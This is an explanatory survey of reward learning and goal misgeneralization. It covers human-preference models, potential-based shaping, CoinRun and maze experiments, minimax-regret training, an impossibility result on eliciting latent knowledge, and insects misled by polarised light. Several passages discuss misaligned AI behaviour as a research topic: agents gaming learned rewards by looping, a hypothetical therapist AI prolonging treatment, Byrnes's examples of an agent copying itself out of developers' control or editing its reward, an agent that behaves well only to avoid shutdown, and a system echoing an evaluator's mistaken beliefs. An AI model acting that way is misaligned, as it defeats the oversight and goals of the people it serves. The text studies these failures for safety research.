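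There is some evidence that people do take the future into account. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two short clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The sum of rewards favours the first clip, because only the scrape has incurred a penalty so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

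Their alternative model uses the advantage of an action, which measures how good the action is compared with the best one available:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

Q* is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* and then acts as well as possible. The best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. (Knox and colleagues call the negative of this quantity regret, but it applies to single actions rather than to a whole policy.)

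To test the two models, they taught people recruited online to play a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. The van gains 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and usually loses a point or two for each move. They kept 1,812 answers from 50 people after removing those who misunderstood the game. The sum of rewards scored 0.62 and the advantage model 0.57 on the training penalty described earlier, where lower is better and guessing at random scores 0.69. Neither predicted the answers very well. But among pairs of clips with the same difference in rewards, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

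The study used one simple game, and the researchers had taught the players its rewards. With enough answers, both models also led to nearly optimal policies. But the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the sum-of-rewards model, and without those comparisons, its policies were worse than moving at random.

### Advantage mistaken for reward

A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), examines the case where people's answers reflect advantage but developers fit them as if they reflected reward. The fitted function then approximates advantage, which is much less dangerous than approximating value.

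If the function matches the advantage exactly, the best action in every state gives 0 and every other action gives less. The agent can collect at most 0 in total, and only by always taking a best action, so its best policies are the same as under the true reward. In the three-state example, the advantage of staying at the intermediate state is about −1.19, and that of moving on is 0. The pure value proxy would give the agent 18.6 for every step it stayed.

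The two results look contradictory because the advantage model and the model that includes the end state's value can predict the same answers. In a deterministic task, the advantages in a clip add up to its rewards plus the value of its end state minus the value of its start state, and the start values cancel when two clips start in the same state. But the two groups fit different kinds of reward. Marklund and colleagues fit a reward that depends only on the state, so the agent keeps receiving the value of a promising state for as long as it stays there. Knox and colleagues fit a reward that also depends on the action, so it can penalise the agent for wasting time in that state. Knox and colleagues also use clips with different starts, which help to determine how rewards in one state compare with those in another.

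Advantage learned from real data is only approximate, and small errors can add up if the agent can go round in a loop. Comparing clips of equal length also can't determine whether every step's reward should be slightly higher or lower, because adding the same amount to every step changes both clips' totals equally. This matters a lot in tasks that can end early, where a robot that loses 1 point a step will hurry to its goal, but one that gains 1 point a step will avoid the goal for as long as it can.

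Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests on 90 small grid worlds, comparing an agent that maximised the learned function as a reward with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two agents performed differently in 75 tests. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the best available loop had a positive or negative total reward. If the total is positive, the agent maximising reward never finishes, even when it should, and if the total is negative, it finishes even when it should carry on.

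One partial fix is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for the extra steps. This brings the top score in each state closer to 0. Knox and colleagues conclude that mistaking advantage for reward is not ruinous on average, but they warn that it often arbitrarily biases the agent towards or against ending the task.

They consider this bias especially important because developers relied mainly on human feedback to make language models safe. The usual training method for chatbots treats each whole response as a single decision and maximises its immediate score, so it produces the same policy whether the score is a reward or an advantage. This no longer holds if developers add up learned scores over a long conversation or a multi-step task.

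### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

An exact advantage is harmless because it is a case of potential-based shaping, a method that Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in 1999. Designers choose a function Φ, called the potential, that gives higher numbers to more promising states. They then replace the reward *r* for a step from *s* to *s′* with

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Apart from discounting, this enforces the rule that the reappearing targets in the boat race broke: undoing progress costs as much as making it earned. Over T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

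$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the task goes on forever, discounting shrinks the first term to 0, provided that Φ is bounded. If the task ends, designers set the potential of the final state to 0. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains. It depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

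Suppose the designers of the three-state example use the states' values as potentials, without discounting. The agent gains a bonus of 18.6 on entering the intermediate state and 1.2 on reaching the goal, then loses 19.8 on returning to the common state. The bonuses sum to zero over a round trip. If the agent stays in the intermediate state, it gets no further bonus and still loses 1 point a step. With V* as the potential, the shaped reward has the same form as the temporal-difference error, and its average over possible next states is the advantage.

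This partly supports an objection that Marklund and colleagues consider, that rewarding useful steps merely helps an agent learn faster. For potential-based shaping, the objection is right. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with these bonuses makes the same updates as one whose initial value estimates include the potentials, so the bonuses only give it a head start. Knox and colleagues likewise found that agents learned faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward. But *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only a marginal improvement in learning speed on a humanoid robot, although the method tolerated changes in the size of the bonuses better than ordinary shaping did.

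But the objection fails when an agent keeps its bonus for progress that it later undoes. Marklund and colleagues cite a simulated bicycle from 1998 whose designers rewarded it for getting closer to a goal. The bicycle learned to circle the goal at varying distances and never reached it. The standard way of fitting a reward to comparisons does not guarantee that an agent will lose such bonuses when it undoes its progress.

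### When the dynamics change

Even a learned reward whose bonuses do cancel may stop being harmless when the environment changes. The shaping formula uses the state the agent actually reaches. A learned advantage depends only on the current state and the action, so it has the old expectation about the next state built in. Let P be the dynamics under which developers fitted the function, and P′ the dynamics the agent now faces. If the true reward for each action stays the same, then

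$$A_P(s,a) = \big[r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P'}V(s') - V(s)\big] + \gamma\big[\mathbb{E}_{P}V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{P'}V(s')\big].$$

The first bracket is potential-based shaping under the new dynamics and is harmless. The second is an extra reward for actions that used to lead to better states than they do now, and it may not cancel over time.

In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a person wrongly believes that a robot can leave a grid on one side and reappear on the other. In a simplified version, five cells lie in a row with treasure in the fifth, and each move subtracts 1 point. The person thinks that moving left from the first cell leads straight to the treasure. Under that belief, that move has an advantage of 0, while walking right from the first cell to the treasure has a total advantage of −3.

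In fact, there is a wall on the left. A robot that treats these advantages as rewards will push against the wall forever, although the treasure is only four moves away. At every step it gets 0 by its own reward and loses a true point. The same would happen if the row had wrapped around during training and somebody had built the wall later. With proper shaping, the robot would lose 1 point for each push because it would end up where it started, so it would walk right instead. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is one attempt to separate a reward from the shaping mixed into it.

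Marklund and Van Roy propose learning a reward and a value function together from a person's comparisons of clips, so that the value function can capture the person's beliefs. They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid, one of whom believed the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the shared reward from either person's comparisons, but needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce its typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the person's beliefs about what would come next then cancelled out.

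The simulated people answered exactly as the method assumed, so the test does not show that the method would work on real people. Marklund and Van Roy themselves conclude that it can still learn the wrong reward if people judge clips by advantage and have false beliefs about the environment.

### Beyond the three-state example

Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment sensitive to conflation. First, the agent cannot often visit the states with high reward. Second, it can often visit some states that have high value but a true reward well below average. They have not proved that these features are enough in general, and they say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value.

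Marklund and colleagues' best evidence from a trained agent comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must use a ladder to reach a key. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high while the agent climbed, which fits conflation of means and ends, since climbing is useful but earns nothing in itself. In another game, Private Eye, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. It sometimes jumped and missed, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a separate fault in the learned reward. They interpreted both cases afterwards and did not measure how much conflation either involved. The agents did no harm beyond playing badly.

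Marklund and colleagues also give two hypothetical examples. One is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A reward model fitted to comparisons of their sessions might reward each short success. The AI would then get more reward from keeping a patient on one-minute exercises indefinitely than from curing them, because a cured patient no longer needs therapy. The other is an agent whose operators want it to shut down. If the learned reward favours steps towards shutdown, the agent may keep taking such steps and never finish.

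In both examples, success ends the agent's chance to earn more reward. This is common in real tasks, so the first condition is plausible well outside the three-state example. Two video games are too little evidence to show how often learned rewards contain enough value to keep an agent from finishing. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting how long an agent may work on a task, or by giving the reward for a subgoal only once. Marklund and colleagues caution that after such a repair the agent may get stuck on another subgoal.

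## Agents that learn a goal that only resembled the intended one

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward, one that favours only what the designers want. If another goal would have earned the same rewards throughout training, the agent may learn that goal instead of the intended one and pursue it competently in new situations where the two differ, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

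### Several goals, one training record

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for touching a coin, and the coin lies at the far right of every training level. The agent would earn the same points in training whether its goal was to get the coin, to get to the far right, or to get points for their own sake. Training changes the agent only in response to the points it receives, so the points cannot determine which of these goals it learns. That depends partly on chance and partly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some things more easily than others.

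Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a customer, Alice. She scores a flight by subtracting 1 for each unit of cost, 5 for each stop and 3 if it flies at night. The assistant happens to wrongly infer that she adds 1 for each unit of cost, subtracts 5 for each stop and adds 2 for a night flight. The table shows one of the lists it learned from and a new list with only non-stop flights.

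| List | Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Non-stop, night, cost 7 | −10 | 9 |
| Training | One stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Training | One stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New | Non-stop, day, cost 4 | −4 | 4 |
| New | Non-stop, night, cost 9 | −12 | 11 |

Alice and the assistant choose the same flight from the training list because both sets of weights rank the non-stop flight first. From the new list, the assistant books the expensive night flight, even though every example it learned from accurately recorded what she wanted.

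*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) names two conditions for this failure. First, training must be varied enough to teach robust skills. Otherwise the agent memorises a sequence of moves and fails when anything changes. Second, a proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not later. Both conditions are common in real problems, but they don't guarantee failure. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it uses simpler features or because the agent achieves it more often.

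### The founding demonstrations

Langosco et al. (2022) and Shah et al. (2022) ran the foundational experiments that demonstrated goal misgeneralization in trained agents.

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the right end next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

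The researchers also trained agents with the coin moved in some levels. Moving it in 2% of them greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often reduced it further. As a baseline, they measured how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Even agents trained without moved coins missed it less often than this, so the coin may have had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no such influence, because their agent scored nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible. When they placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level.

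A little variety in training is not always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner during training, and the agent learned to go to that corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner and made the region larger and larger. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer reliably led to the cheese.

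In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and was then tested with a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, and nothing in its training showed that shape mattered more than color.

A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. The reward was correct and gave nothing for keys, though the behavior resembles the confusion of means and ends in learned rewards.

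Shah and colleagues' main example is the agent that kept following a misleading expert round the coloured spheres. Its developers built it to learn from others. In training, its partner sometimes vanished partway through an episode, so the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. It earned reward only for its own visits to the spheres, though it was also trained separately to predict where the partner was.

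This agent also received its past rewards as an input, so it could in principle have detected that following its partner was lowering its score. But this had never happened in training, so the agent had no chance to learn when to stop following. Its developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

Sometimes the training data contain evidence against the wrong goal, but too little to stop the agent from learning it. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent earns a point for each apple, loses one when a monster hits it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so shields were nearly always useful. Although only apples earned it points, in 200-step episodes it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have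 this problem.

Neither paper shows how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce it.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

An agent may score badly in a new environment because it has lost its skills there or because it is pursuing the wrong goal. To tell these cases apart, Langosco and colleagues test whether assuming that the agent is heading for some goal predicts its path better than assuming that it follows a simple fixed rule about what to do next to a wall or an open square. If it does and the reward is low, they call the failure goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new environment.

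Langosco and colleagues tried their test on paths they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was pursuing a goal when the paths led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when they mostly wandered at random. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that it is hard to know in advance which goals to consider.

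They also looked for the wrong goal inside the CoinRun agent. Its training method uses an "actor", which is the policy, and a "critic", which is a value function that helps train the actor. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had also learned the wrong goal. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 trials. A single agent can therefore contain two different wrong goals, in this case reaching the wall and moving right, and inspecting one part of the agent may not reveal what it will do.

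### What decides which goal an agent learns

The founding papers did not establish which of the possible goals an agent is likely to learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this question using 108 agents trained to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in small mazes. Twelve agents had a single goal, while the rest learned one goal and then trained on a second. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, recording which object it reached first in 100 mazes per pair.

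The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that nothing in training had required them to have consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score and used the logistic model, which also turns reward differences into predicted human preferences. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, then predicted which object an agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. They were right 89.73% of the time.

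These agents relied more on shape than on colour, whereas the agent that chose between a gem and a line relied on colour. Both studies used convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, so the type of network alone does not determine which feature an agent relies on.

Agents' preferences also depended on their training history. After training on a second goal, they still sought features found only in the first. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned less about the second goal's new features, so reversing the order of training could change their final preferences considerably. Brown and Young's model predicts an agent's preferences from its training history using only a few parameters. Developers train current language models in several stages, some meant to shape the models' values, but nobody yet knows whether the same patterns hold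 for them.

A readable policy offers another kind of advance warning. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, trained in a grid where the goal and some lava never moved. The tree itself showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. By Shah and colleagues' standard, this looks more like a failure of capability than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

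### Plans judged by a learned value function

The CoinRun agent reacts to what is on the screen and does not plan ahead. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, describes how misgeneralization would work in an agent that does plan ahead. Such an agent thinks of a plan and predicts its consequences with a learned model of the world. It then uses its value function to judge whether those consequences are good (Byrnes, 2021, *My AGI Threat Model*). The true reward arrives and corrects the value function only after the agent has carried out the plan.

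Suppose the value function rates a new plan at 5 and the best familiar plan at 3. The agent carries out the new plan, which turns out to be worth −10. The error is −10 − 5 = −15, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the plan's rating falls to −2.5. The agent then goes back to the familiar plan, so in this case one bad outcome is enough to correct the mistake.

Correction fails if the plan cannot be undone. Byrnes's examples are plans to copy the agent out of its developers' control or to edit the reward function. Correction also fails if the value function underrates a plan, because the agent never tries the plan and so never discovers the error, much as a person may avoid ever trying an addictive drug. The value function is most likely to be wrong about innovative plans, since they lead to situations unlike those it learned from. Better planning makes this problem worse because it finds more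 of these plans.

Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem*, last revised in 2026, treats this failure as one half of a larger problem. Designers need a reward that matches what they want, and they need a value function that rates plans by the reward they would actually earn. Byrnes lists the reward's ambiguity as one obstacle to the second requirement, because the agent's experience fits many different ideas of what the reward was for.

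Byrnes is arguing about future agents and reports no experiment. The CoinRun results support one step of the argument, because the critic learned to value the wrong thing. But the actor chose its actions without using the critic, and an agent that planned with that critic would presumably have stopped at the wall. The CoinRun agents had also finished learning before the test, whereas the agents Byrnes describes never stop learning. Continued learning would probably stop an agent from ignoring coins, since it would get no reward for reaching the end without one, but it would not help with a plan that the agent can carry out only once.

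### Levels that distinguish two goals

Moving the coin in 2% of levels helped because it produced levels where running to the end earned nothing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory on such levels.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal in that level is also best for the true goal. For example, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing for the proxy "go to the corner". With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a level is *C*-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than *C* short of the best possible true return. A share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are *C*-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

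Write J*(π; Λ) for the average true return of policy π over a distribution of levels Λ. Ordinary training tries to maximise this average over the training levels, but it never does so perfectly, so suppose it may stop at any policy within ε of the best. The first theorem says that if α ≤ ε, one of the policies it may stop at satisfies

$$J^*(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} J^*(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} J^*(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C,$$

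and is also the best possible policy for the proxy goal in deployment. In words, if distinguishing levels are rare enough, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can pass as nearly optimal in training and then fail badly.

The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy in every level and loses more than *C* in each distinguishing one. In training, it loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than *C* on a share β of levels. For example, if α = 0.001, ε = 0.01, β = 0.95 and *C* = 0.9, a mouse that always runs to the corner scores within 0.001 of the best possible in training but falls more than 0.855 short in deployment.

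The theorem shows that ordinary training permits this policy, but it doesn't establish how likely the policy is. More precise optimisation would exclude it, since the mouse loses more than αC on average in training, but here that requires getting within 0.0009 of the best possible score. In one of their maze games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that running ordinary training for much longer improved robustness only slightly.

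### Minimising the worst regret

Their alternative is to judge a policy by its regret on whichever distribution of levels makes that regret largest. Picture an opponent who looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of what was possible. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the opponent moves the cheese away from the corner. Minimax expected regret means choosing the policy whose largest expected regret is as small as possible. The second theorem says that if

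$$\max_{\Lambda}\text{Regret}(\pi;\Lambda) \le \min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}\text{Regret}(\pi';\Lambda) + \varepsilon,$$

then

$$J^*(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} J^*(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon.$$

So a policy that comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best true return in deployment, no matter how rare distinguishing levels were in training.

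The proof starts from the fact that the policy can observe which level it is in. Some policy therefore acts optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels, including the deployment distribution. If the policy observes only part of the level, the bound becomes ε plus the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve.

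Both theorems use ε for the allowed gap from the optimum, but one measures average score and the other measures worst-case regret. The mouse that runs to the corner is within 0.001 of the best average score, yet its worst-case regret is above 0.9. To get within 0.01 of the smallest worst-case regret, an agent must do well in every level, including those that almost never occur, and the theorem does not provide a way to train such an agent.

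It matters that the opponent picks mazes for high regret and not just for low scores, because some mazes have no route to the cheese and every agent scores 0 in them. An opponent that picked mazes for low scores could choose these forever and teach the agent nothing. Regret in these mazes is 0, so an opponent that picks for high regret has no reason to choose them.

### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested real training methods, which only approximate this ideal, in three maze games. In the first, the cheese is normally in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is normally on a dish, and distinguishing levels separate the cheese from the dish. In the third, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while nearly all distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested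 the agents only on distinguishing levels.

Under ordinary training, which drew levels at random, agents in the corner game and the keys game kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the dish game, 1% was enough, and in CoinRun, 2% was. These results suggest that no single share of such levels is safe across tasks.

The regret-based methods store levels on which the agent's regret seems high and train on them repeatedly. One of them, ACCEL, also creates similar levels by making small random edits to stored ones. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods led to the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so when even fewer were. The most capable version was ACCEL given the exact best possible score in each maze, which the researchers computed by solving the maze. It was robust in all three games,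 even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

Nobody can compute the best possible score outside simple mazes, so the more practical versions use the highest score the agent has reached on that level instead. If a mouse has never found the cheese in some maze, its highest and current scores there are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0 although its true regret is 1. The method then drops the level that the mouse most needs to practise. This problem was worst in the keys game, where an agent seldom does well on a distinguishing level by luck. ACCEL with the estimated regret did worse there than ordinary training.

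The methods can also amplify only the distinguishing levels they find. As these levels became rarer, the methods trained on fewer of them, and most eventually failed. When training contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create some. The researchers had chosen edits for the main experiments that could not create distinguishing levels.

### Whether the assumptions hold

The theory assumes that developers can train an agent in distinguishing levels. The levels they can generate must include some that expose the proxy, though they do not need to know what the proxy is or which levels expose it. For the agent that followed an expert, a generator that varied only the terrain and the order of the spheres would never have produced a partner that was wrong. Developers could easily include such a partner, but they would have to think of doing so.

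Shah and colleagues give a harder example. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life, and she always meets friends in restaurants. The assistant could learn to book restaurants or to arrange whatever she prefers. Only something like a pandemic would distinguish these goals, and the assistant's developers would have had little reason to simulate one. Many features of the world never vary in training, and developers cannot list them all.

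The hardest case is an agent that behaves well only because it expects its developers to shut it down otherwise. A distinguishing level, one that separates this agent from an agent with the intended goal, would have to let it misbehave without being shut down. A real level of this kind would be dangerous, and a simulated one would work only if the agent believed it was real.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels, and acknowledge that it may not be. Designers have tested a reward least in rare situations, and searching for high regret makes errors there matter more. Suppose that in one maze in 10,000, a faulty sensor gives a reward of 1 for reaching a dead end and nothing for reaching the cheese. In ordinary training, a mouse that goes to the cheese anyway loses only 0.0001 on average, so the fault barely affects it. But its measured regret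 in that maze is 1, so a regret-based method would keep returning to the maze until the mouse learned to go to the dead end. The method amplifies rare errors in the reward just as it amplifies rare evidence about the goal. The second theorem would still hold, but it would apply to the faulty reward instead of the intended one.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI system that answers questions and is rewarded when its answers seem correct to an evaluator. The paper shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every system that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances gives the answers the evaluator believes, including the wrong ones. No such system is honest, in the sense of reporting its own best guess.

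### When training cannot tell the goals apart

Friedl and colleagues also prove a general result about goals that fit the same training equally well. They call a training environment ambiguous between the true goal and another goal if the two have the same best policies under every variation that training includes. Let S be the set of those variations, and let J*_σ and Ĵ_σ be the expected returns for the true and the other goal under variation σ. The environment is ambiguous if

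$$\arg\max_{\pi} J^*_\sigma(\pi) = \arg\max_{\pi} \hat J_\sigma(\pi) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in S.$$

Suppose also that under some variation outside S, every policy that is best for the other goal is very bad for the true one. If the training method may produce any agent that performs perfectly in training, it may produce one that pursues the other goal under that variation.

This result follows almost immediately from the definitions, but it is useful because it rules out several remedies. In the first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the wrong goal could persist because training was imprecise and the evidence against it was rare. An ambiguous environment contains no such evidence, so more precise training, more data from the same situations and perfectly correct feedback do not help. Minimax regret does not help either. It works when the opponent can reach levels where the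 goals differ, and an environment with those levels is unambiguous.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every training label is right, the system may learn either to judge whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These two goals differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find, so the engineer cannot correctly label the cases that would distinguish them. Developers could plant subtle faults themselves so that they know the right labels, but this covers only the kinds of fault they can invent.

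The result depends on the training method not favouring any of the agents that perform perfectly in training, but real methods do favour some over others. Brown and Young's agents learned some features more readily than others, and their training history helped to predict which. Developers who understood these tendencies well enough could choose a form of training that favoured the intended goal, even without a level that distinguished it from the alternatives. So far, Brown and Young have made such predictions only for simple mazes containing coloured shapes.

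## The comparison with evolved drives

In these experiments, agents learned wrong goals in games and mazes. Animals provide much older evidence of a similar problem. They respond to cues that were associated with survival and reproduction among their ancestors, but those cues can mislead them when their surroundings change, as sweetness does in the food example.

In what biologists call an evolutionary trap, the environment changes and an animal that follows a formerly reliable cue picks an option that harms its survival or reproduction. Some traps involve a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one. For example, the zoologist Niko Tinbergen showed that oystercatchers tried to sit on a giant model egg in preference to their own. An ordinary cue in the wrong place can also create a trap.

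### Insects that lay eggs on roads

Mayflies have to lay their eggs in water, and they find it by the light it reflects. Water polarises light horizontally, so the reflected waves vibrate mostly from side to side. Horizontal polarisation was a good guide to water until people built dark, shiny surfaces that polarise light the same way.

*Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* describes mayflies swarming at an asphalt bridge over the Danube in the summers of 2012 and 2013. Females of this species fly upstream along the river. The bridge interrupted the polarised light from the water, the lamps drew the swarm in, and masses of females laid their eggs on the dry road. Earlier observers had recorded 1.5 million mayflies on a lit road surface in a single night.

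Observations at a bridge cannot easily separate the effect of polarisation from that of lamps or dark surfaces. A field experiment in *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* separates these effects better. The researchers counted the landings of another mayfly species on smooth black plastic, a matte black coating with the texture of a rose petal, and the same coating under glass. The plastic attracted the most mayflies, the glass-covered coating fewer, and the bare coating almost none. The bare coating was also black but polarised light much more weakly than the other two surfaces, so darkness alone does not explain the landings.

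Dragonflies also mistake shiny surfaces for water. *Polarized vision in the eyes of the most effective predators*, a review, describes Wildermuth's observations in Swiss strawberry fields that farmers had covered with shiny black plastic. Dragonflies and damselflies gathered there, far from water, and tried to lay eggs on the plastic. Günther saw pairs of another species lay eggs on the metallic-green bonnet of a parked car. *Method to improve the survival of night-swarming mayflies near bridges* reports that solar panels, glass buildings and gravestones also mislead water insects.

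In all these cases, people changed the insects' surroundings while the insects stayed the same, so the failure is a distribution shift. The cases are weaker evidence about learned goals, because mayflies probably inherit their response to polarised light, and nothing in these studies suggests that they learn it from a reward.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Many animals do learn from inherited rewards, such as the taste of food. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which inherited reward would bring a learning animal the most reproductive success. Their framework starts with a particular learner A, a set of possible reward functions, and a distribution P over the environments the learner might be born into. A fitness function F scores a whole life history h. The optimal reward function is then

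$$r_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big],$$

where ⟨A(r), E⟩ stands for the learner living in environment E with reward r. To find this function, one would give the learner each candidate reward, let it live many lives in different environments, and keep the reward with the highest average fitness. Fitness has the place of the intended objective here, and the inherited reward is a proxy for it. The reward captures what all the environments have in common, for example that food satisfies hunger. Within its own lifetime, the agent learns a value function that captures local facts, such as where the food is.

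One candidate reward copies fitness, so the optimal reward can never do worse than that one. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a foraging experiment in which it does much better. The agent lives for 10,000 steps in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the agent can see it only from the same square. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten.

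The agent plans with a learned model of the world that wrongly treats the agent's current observation as complete, so the model cannot keep track of which corridors the agent has just checked. The researchers combined a reward for eating with a novelty reward of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. They averaged the results over 200 lifetimes.

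| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of fitness | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck after its first worm. Its model predicted more food where it had found food before, but the next worm never appears there. Under the best reward, an action the agent has not taken for ten steps earns about 0.89, while eating adds only 0.15. An agent with this reward gets most of it for something other than eating, yet it eats about 376 times as many worms as the agent rewarded only for eating.

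Nothing in this world changed between training and use. The best reward differs from fitness because it makes up for the learner's flawed model. A potential-based shaping bonus could not have done this, since it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the best policy under the flawed model got stuck. Singh and colleagues cite a related argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. A desire to have as many descendants as possible would best serve the fitness of an agent that fully understood how the world works, but an agent without that understanding does better if it also values eating and sex for themselves.

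A reward that compensates for a limitation may become a hindrance when the limitation goes away. If the foraging agent could remember which corridors it had checked, it could find worms without a novelty reward, and such a strong one would presumably distract it.

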